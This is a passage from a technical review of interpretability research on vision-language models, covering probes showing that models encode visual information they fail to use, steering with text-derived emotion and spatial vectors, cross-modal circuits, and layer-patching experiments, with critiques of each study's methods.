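| Task | Guessing | DINOv2, read directly | Model with DINOv2 | Same model, blank picture | CLIP, read directly | Model with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 38.4% | 29.7% |
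| Match points in two views of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 53.2% | 18.1% |
| Say which object is closer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Match parts with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 29.5% | 17.1% |
| Match art styles | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 76.1% | 53.8% |
| Find the different 3D object | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 50.3% | 32.8% |

The models given pictures did little better than the model given a blank image, and sometimes did worse. When Fu and colleagues read the encoders' outputs directly, DINOv2 was the best on five of the six tasks, but none of those advantages carried over to the full model. They saw similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had also trained the image encoder. These are older open models, and current ones may do better.

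The comparison favours the direct reading in one respect. The researchers gave it the coordinates of the marked points, whereas the model had to find small labels in the picture, compare the points and answer with a letter. The model may therefore have failed some questions because it couldn't find the points, not because it couldn't compare them.

Fu and colleagues repeated the direct readings on the visual tokens at the projector and in the layers of the language model to see where the information went. The readings worked about as well there, apart from sharp drops in the last layer for some tasks, so the information survives through most of the model. A word-based tool would probably not reveal it, because no single word means "the same corner of the building as point B".

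Soft prompts of one to ten vectors, trained on 1,000 examples, improved the models only slightly. This fits the theory that a prefix mostly selects skills the model already has. Retraining part of the language model on 5,000 examples usually helped more than retraining the same number of weights in the encoder or the projector, and it increased attention to the marked points. This is good evidence that a language model can learn to use the information. It doesn't show that the original language model had any way to use it, so "unused" here may mean that the model never learned the skill.

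*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar gap for judging the slant of a surface from its texture. Linear probes on the image encoders of four models suggested that the problem lies in passing the information to language. Qwen2-Audio's poor descriptions of speaking style showed that speech models can have this gap too.

### Errors with and without evidence

These comparisons show that models can fail to use visual information, but not how often this causes their mistakes. *Encoded but Unused* estimates the share of mistakes this causes on questions about an object's colour, material or shape. The researchers ran LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 6,000 photographs. When a model gave a wrong answer, they tested whether its visual tokens contained evidence for the right one.

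The VELens method does use the vocabulary, but it ignores the top-ranked words. It applies the logit lens to the visual tokens inside the object's bounding box. For a yellow car, it calculates the share of other colour words that rank below "yellow" in each patch, then averages this share over the patches. A logistic regression combines the averages from all the layers. The table compares VELens with two alternatives by AUC, the probability that a true attribute scores higher than a false one (0.5 is chance).

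| Method | LLaVA: colour | Material | Shape | Qwen: colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VELens | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Linear probe on the full vectors | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Highest logit-lens probability | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The last method, which Jiang and colleagues had used to detect invented objects, does much worse than VELens, even though both start from the same logit-lens scores. "Yellow" might rank only 2,000th in the whole vocabulary and still rank first among the colours. So some of the information that word-based tools seem to miss is in their output, but researchers can find it only if they know which alternatives to compare.

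VELens deals fairly well with the usual objection that a probe can memorise its training data. Its classifier gets only one number per layer, which leaves little room for memorising. A version trained on all but one attribute value also detected the held-out value, and did so better than the alternatives.

A correct answer also requires finding the object. The best test for this measured whether the object's name in the question attended more to patches inside the bounding box than outside it. The researchers attributed an error to unused evidence if the probes detected both the object and the right attribute, and to missing evidence otherwise. Unused evidence accounted for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

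Because the probes make mistakes, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each picture and compared how often the probes failed to find the evidence:

lower bound = 1 − P(not found, original picture) / P(not found, noisy picture)

For LLaVA, the first probability is 15.6%, and the published bound of 77.5% implies that the second is about 69%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%. The calculation assumes that the probes fail to find evidence at least as often when it is truly missing as in the noisy pictures.

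That assumption could be wrong for objects with a typical colour. "Yellow" might rank highly at the patches of any banana, even if the model had not encoded the colour of this one. The probe would then wrongly indicate that it had. The bound would not correct for this mistake, because noise hides the banana as well as its colour and so removes the false cue. Testing the probe on green bananas and other objects with unusual colours would show how much this matters.

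The attention test could bias the estimate in the other direction. If the question's tokens attend to the wrong place, the method classifies the error as missing evidence, even though the visual tokens may contain all the information required to answer.

*Encoded but Unused* also tried to correct the errors by increasing attention to the object at every layer. This fixed 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others, but it turned 4.7% of correct answers into wrong ones. The difference between the two groups of errors supports separating them, since extra attention should help more when there is something to find. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, likewise found that deeper layers often attend to the right part of a picture when the answer is wrong, and they improved accuracy in several model families by highlighting those regions. But about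 three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence in *Encoded but Unused* remained. In those cases, the model may need more than attention to the right place, or the probe may have detected something that the model could not use.

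## Steering and patching: does the model treat these vectors like text?

Interventions test how the rest of the model responds to a vector more directly than labels and probes, which only describe the vector. For example, "happy" might be the nearest word to a patch of a smiling face even if the later layers process that patch differently from the word. Researchers can take a direction learned only from text, add it to the vectors at image positions, and check whether the model's answers about the picture change to match. If they do, the later layers respond to that direction at both image and text positions, so images and text share part of the mechanism.

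A successful intervention shows that the model can respond to a direction, but not that it was using the direction beforehand. A strong intervention can also make a word more likely in any answer, whatever the picture shows.

### Emotion directions learned from stories

In September 2026, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, tested this with anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. For the text vectors, they ran thousands of stories about characters with each emotion through a vision-language model and averaged the activations. For the image vectors, they averaged the visual tokens of pictures that expressed each emotion. If μₑ is the average for emotion e, and μ̄ the average over all six, the starting point is

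dₑ = μₑ − μ̄

They then removed the main directions in which neutral stories or pictures vary and scaled the result to length one to get the emotion vector vₑ.

Next, they showed the model photographs of faces from two collections, RAF-DB and AffectNet. At every image position in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, they computed

h′ = h + 0.5 ρ vₑ

where ρ is the average length of the vectors at that layer. They asked how the person felt and measured the change in the log-probability of the matching emotion word.

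| Model | Cosine between text and image vectors | RAF-DB: text vector | RAF-DB: image vector | AffectNet: text vector | AffectNet: image vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.24–0.25 | +6.07 | +5.34 | +4.77 | +4.96 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.23–0.24 | +2.40 | +1.88 | +1.88 | +2.19 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.19–0.20 | +1.33 | +1.25 | +1.20 | +1.29 |

The text vectors worked about as well as the image vectors in all three models, despite the low cosine similarities. In Qwen3-VL, they multiplied the probability of the matching word by about 430 and 120 on average. The other five emotions became less likely, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

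These increases are less dramatic than they sound, because most of the photographs showed a different emotion and the matching word often started out very unlikely. In another test, image vectors changed Qwen3-VL's answer for 47% of the RAF-DB photographs on average. But the vector for disgust produced the answer "disgusted" for fewer than 1% of AffectNet photographs. The vectors were fairly specific to emotion, since answers about the person's gender changed only 2% of the time.

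They were less specific to the picture. The effect was still roughly 70% as large when the question was about someone who wasn't in the photograph or about the assistant itself. Much of the effect may therefore be a general tendency to name the emotion, with a smaller part tied to the face.

Xing and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-VL normally relies on such directions. They removed the five-dimensional space that the six image vectors span after centring, and accuracy on RAF-DB fell from 99.3% to 81.4%. Removing a random five-dimensional space left accuracy at 98.8%. The model evidently uses these directions to recognise emotions, though it also has other information. Repeating the removal with text vectors would test more directly whether the model normally relies on directions shared with text.

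### Different directions with similar effects

Image and text vectors can look very different yet have similar effects, partly because an emotion vector is a difference between averages, which cancels any offset that all image vectors share. The low similarity between whole image and text vectors comes largely from such offsets, so it matters much less for emotion vectors.

The later layers may also respond to only a small part of each vector. Suppose that they respond to a direction r, and write the text vector t and the image vector v as

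t = a r + u,  v = a r + w

where r, t and v have length one, and r, u and w are at right angles to each other. The cosine between t and v is then a². If it is 0.24, a is about 0.49, so both vectors push equally far along r. They have the same effect even though the unrelated parts, u and w, account for 76% of each vector's squared length.

Evidence from Qwen3-VL fits this explanation. Xing and colleagues aligned the three models and averaged their emotion vectors to get a space of at most five dimensions that captures the shared differences among the emotions. They then split each Qwen3-VL vector into the part inside this space and the remainder. The part inside steered the model slightly more strongly than the whole vector did, and the remainder had very little effect. A cosine over all 4,096 coordinates can therefore be low mainly because of parts that hardly affect the answer.

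Emotion vectors transfer between models only if the models use the same coordinates. Vectors from Ministral-3 had a cosine of about zero with those from Qwen3-VL, and adding them to Qwen3-VL changed the log-probability of the matching emotion by only 0.04. After a rotation was fitted between the two models, using their activations for 3,000 ordinary photographs and no emotion labels, the same vectors raised the log-probability by 3.33. Vectors from InternVL3.5 worked in Qwen3-VL without any rotation, probably because both models' language models descend from Qwen3. Their separate training on images seems to have left much of the shared coordinate system intact.

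### Using text directions to improve answers

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took steering vectors from text-only language models and applied them to vision-language models built from those models (*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*). The vectors therefore can't reflect anything the vision-language models learned from images.

In their simplest example, they took an SAE feature for "red" from Gemma-2-9B and added its direction at the image positions while PaliGemma2-10B processed a plain yellow-orange picture. As they increased the strength, the most likely colour word became "orange" and then "red". The model seems to have combined the added red with the yellow in the picture, since there would be no obvious reason for "orange" to rise first if the vector merely promoted the word "red". However, "orange" could also have risen because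 it is related to "red" in text.

The main experiments used broader concepts. To make a vector for spatial relations, the researchers averaged the activations at words that express such relations and subtracted the average for other words in the same sentences. They chose the best layer and strength on 500 to 600 training questions, then tested the vector on 150 new ones. The table gives accuracy on questions about spatial relations.

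| Model | No steering | Vector at text positions | Vector at image positions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |

The gains at image positions were the smallest in every model. Out of 150 questions, one model answered four more correctly, another answered one fewer, and the third answered five more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from how the model processes the question. The gains for counting were even smaller, at most 2.7 points with this kind of vector.

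These vectors also differ from the emotion vectors in the information they could add. A vector for spatial relations in general can't specify whether the cup is left or right of the plate. It may instead make the model pay more attention to relations it has already encoded, which would fit the earlier evidence that models often encode information without using it.

The same approach worked on datasets that Gan and colleagues had not used to choose the layer and strength, raising accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 point for written prompts. The largest gain was on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, where Idefics3's counting accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. That gain seems too large to come from a slight improvement in vision. Without steering, Idefics3 had scored higher on a harder version of the dataset, so something about the original version, perhaps the form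 of the expected answer, may have lowered its score. For each dataset, the researchers chose whether to steer at text positions, image positions or both, so these averages don't isolate the effect of steering image vectors.

### Transfer from text to images and back

Some recent models generate pictures as well as text, which lets researchers test transfer in both directions. In October 2026, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues studied three such models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. The image tokens are discrete symbols that the models generate, not projected vectors that they receive, so the results are only indirect evidence about projected inputs.

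For each of eight concepts, they made 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and 100 pairs of edited pictures. The steering vector is the average difference within the pairs. For sentences, they used the activation at the last word, and for pictures, the average over all image tokens. They then added each vector to both kinds of generated token at a range of strengths, and another model judged whether the concept had become more visible than in the unsteered output. They summarised the results across strengths as an area under the curve (AUC) and calculated

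recovery = AUC of the transferred vector / AUC of the native vector

The native vector for pictures is the one made from pictures. The table gives averages over the three models and over early, middle and late layers.

| Concept | Text vector added to images | Image vector added to text |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Young or old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Clean or dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 1.06 | 0.70 |
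| Small or large | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Near or far | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Red or blue | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Vectors transferred in both directions between text and images for most concepts, and better from text to images. Transfer values above 1 partly reflect weak native vectors. In the middle layers, image vectors steered images with an AUC of only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Wang and Li (2026) had earlier found good transfer only from text to images, but mainly in a model that uses separate weights to generate text and images.

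The most effective layers depended on the direction of transfer. Text vectors affected images most strongly in the middle layers of all three models, though the difference was small in UniAR. Image vectors affected text most strongly in UniAR's early layers and in the late layers of the other two.

Text vectors also needed larger strengths than native ones when added to images. The researchers tested each vector up to the strength at which the pictures broke down. This was up to 15 for text vectors and 10 for native ones in UniAR, 5 and 1.5 in Emu3.5, and 1.5 and 0.5 in Liquid. The recovery scores therefore compare vectors over different ranges, and equal strengths would make the transferred vectors look weaker. Some of this difference is expected from the geometry. The two happy–sad vectors in UniAR had a cosine of 0.47, so the text vector would need 1/0.47 ≈ 2.1 times the strength to move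 as far along the image vector. But in the emotion study, text vectors did about as well as image vectors at equal strength.

The failure on left and right may come from the method. Moving a chair across a picture changes which tokens represent it but may barely change the average over all tokens, so the difference between averages would miss most of the change. Adding the same vector at every position is also a poor way to move an object. Left and right were hard to steer even without transfer, so the failure doesn't show that text and images represent them differently.

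Zeng and colleagues found a clear modality gap in UniAR despite the transfer. The average happy picture was more than ten times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. The difference between happy and sad still pointed in a similar direction for pictures and sentences. Vectors for some concepts that belong to one modality also had recognisable effects in the other. A vector for formal language produced pictures with more formal clothes, and a vector for low image resolution made the model write shorter text and describe things as "blurry".

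### When text directions fail

Steering directions derived from text don't always work on images. Rajaram and colleagues found that text-derived vectors changed LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions no more than random vectors did. In one of their models, Kravets and colleagues could rarely remove an object using text features until they trained the projector to suit those features.

Training the language model on images may help steering work, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. It would fit the difference between the emotion study and Gan and colleagues' experiments, whose models had such training, and the work of Kravets and colleagues, who kept their language models frozen. But steering failed in LLaVA-NeXT, whose language model had also learned from images. Jiang and colleagues used text-derived directions to remove invented objects from the captions of InstructBLIP, even though its language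 model was frozen.

How much of the image the concept covers could matter more. A face fills most of a photograph in RAF-DB, so adding "happy" at every position mostly changes positions that show the face. An object may occupy only a few patches, and with CLIP some of the information about it may be at other positions. But editing only a few patches can work, as when Lee, O'Neill and colleagues pushed a dog's patches towards "cat" in the frozen model GLM-5.2.

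That experiment worked with the Jacobian lens's direction but almost never with the unembedding matrix's, so the result depends heavily on which direction is used. Even if the model represents a concept the same way it does for text, steering can fail because researchers picked a direction suited to a different layer.

The strength of the push is another plausible cause. Xing and colleagues set the push to half the average length of the vectors at that layer, which turns an average-length vector by about 27 degrees if the push is at right angles to it. A push of fixed size turns a long vector much less, which may partly explain why Kravets and colleagues' edits rarely worked before they retrained the projector. A good test would vary the positions and the strength separately in one model with one object, and measure strength relative to the length of the vectors.

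### Separate circuits with similar functions

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the parts of a model that process image and text versions of the same task, rather than changing the vectors as steering does. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B five tasks in both versions. In the counting task, for example, the model counted bananas either in a picture or in a written list.

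For each version, they looked for a circuit: a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that is enough to perform the task. They ranked these components by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the activations of all the others with activations from a prompt that had a different answer. Let D be the score of the right answer minus the score of that other answer. The quality of the circuit is

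faithfulness = (D with the circuit − D with everything replaced) / (D with the full model − D with everything replaced)

A circuit had to reach at least 0.8. On average, this took 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

The circuits for the picture and text versions of a task shared 18% of their components on average, after correcting for chance. The overlap was almost zero at the positions of the picture or list, 12% at the question and 38% at the last position, where the answer forms. A neuron or head important for a task in text may therefore do little when the same task uses a picture.

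But different components can do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues swapped corresponding parts of the text and image circuits. Performance barely changed when they swapped the components that process the question or those at the last position, but it fell a lot when they swapped the components that process the picture or the list. The model seems to handle the question and the answer similarly for text and images, and the main difference is in how it processes the picture.

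The swaps also suggest that the 12% overlap at the question understates how much the two versions share. If either set of components works well enough for both versions, the search may have picked different members of a larger group. Comparing two circuits found from separate sets of text prompts would show how much overlap to expect when the task and modality are the same.

Some components seem to convert image input into words. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) connected an image encoder to a frozen copy of GPT-J, a text-only language model. Each MLP neuron in GPT-J adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix gives the words that the neuron promotes. The researchers found neurons that became active on pictures of an object and promoted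 words for it. Switching these neurons off made the words less likely in the caption, while switching off random neurons had little effect.

The projected image vectors activated neurons that GPT-J had formed during training on text. The vectors did not decode to relevant words, which suggests that the translation from image to text takes place inside the language model. This is good evidence that a model can process image vectors partly as it processes text, even when they don't decode to relevant words at the input.

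### Moving image vectors between layers

The differences at image positions may also explain why the models often do worse on pictures than on text. Nikankin and colleagues found that image vectors come to resemble the matching text vectors only in the later layers, which leaves few layers for the model to use them at other positions. They copied image vectors from later layers back into earlier ones and ran the model from there, which closed about a third of the accuracy gap on average.

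Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues tried the opposite in *Process then Retrieve* (November 2026). They copied vectors from early layers into the last three and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without the copied vectors.

| Model | Early image vectors moved to late layers | Early text vectors moved to late layers |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.20 | 34.23 |
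| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.28 | 40.89 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.01 | 11.36 |

The researchers conclude that image tokens enter the model rich in meaning and need little further processing, whereas words gain meaning layer by layer. This fits Krojer and colleagues' finding that image vectors resemble contextualised words from the start. But the output would also barely change if the late layers hardly used the image positions, regardless of which vectors were there.

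The comparison with text is unfair because the text patch covers every position after the picture, including the last, where the model computes its answer. Overwriting that position's final vector with an early one replaces the prediction, so a very large divergence is almost inevitable. Changed vectors at the image positions can affect the answer only through attention in the last two layers. A fairer comparison would patch only the words before the answer position.

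Other results suggest that image vectors do change in useful ways. Nikankin and colleagues improved accuracy by copying late image vectors back into earlier layers, which should not have worked if early and late vectors were interchangeable. Shanbhag and colleagues also report a larger divergence, 0.89, when they moved PaliGemma's early image vectors into the middle layers, where other positions have more opportunity to attend to them. They found that image vectors stay very similar from one layer to the next, but the cosine of about 0.91 at one of the later steps is a turn of about 24 degrees, and several such turns could add up to a large change.

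Independent evidence also suggests that late layers make less use of image positions. In the emotion study, adding an image-derived vector to Qwen3-VL, scaled to the length of the vectors at each layer, raised the matching log-probability by 5.97 at layer 14 but only 1.19 at layer 31 of 36. Blocking attention to an object in LLaVA-1.5 also did less damage in the late layers than in the middle ones. Both explanations may be partly right, and the balance could differ between models. In PaliGemma2-10B, moving early image vectors into the last layers raised the right answer's score by about 3.5, so those layers do seem to use the image positions to some extent.

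The attention figures for PaliGemma are inconclusive. Its last position gave each text position several times as much attention as each image position, which Shanbhag and colleagues see as a sign that text dominates. But the image has 1,024 positions, and at an average weight of 0.0005 each, they would together receive about half of all the attention. The figures also need checking, because at the highest reported average, 0.0013, the image positions' weights would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

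In another test, the researchers replaced some image vectors with the embeddings of similar words, and attention to those positions increased. They suggest that the model attends more to words because words need more processing. However, they took the replacement words from the caption that followed the picture, so each word appeared twice. Language models often attend to earlier copies of a word, which could also explain the increase. Using related words that don't appear in the caption would avoid this problem.

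Researchers could separate the two explanations for the small divergence by replacing the image vectors in the last layers with vectors from a different picture. If the answer stayed the same, the late layers would hardly be using those positions, and the success of the early vectors would be little evidence that they already contain the information the late layers use. If the answer changed to match the other picture, but did not change when early vectors from the original picture were used instead, the early vectors would already contain that information.
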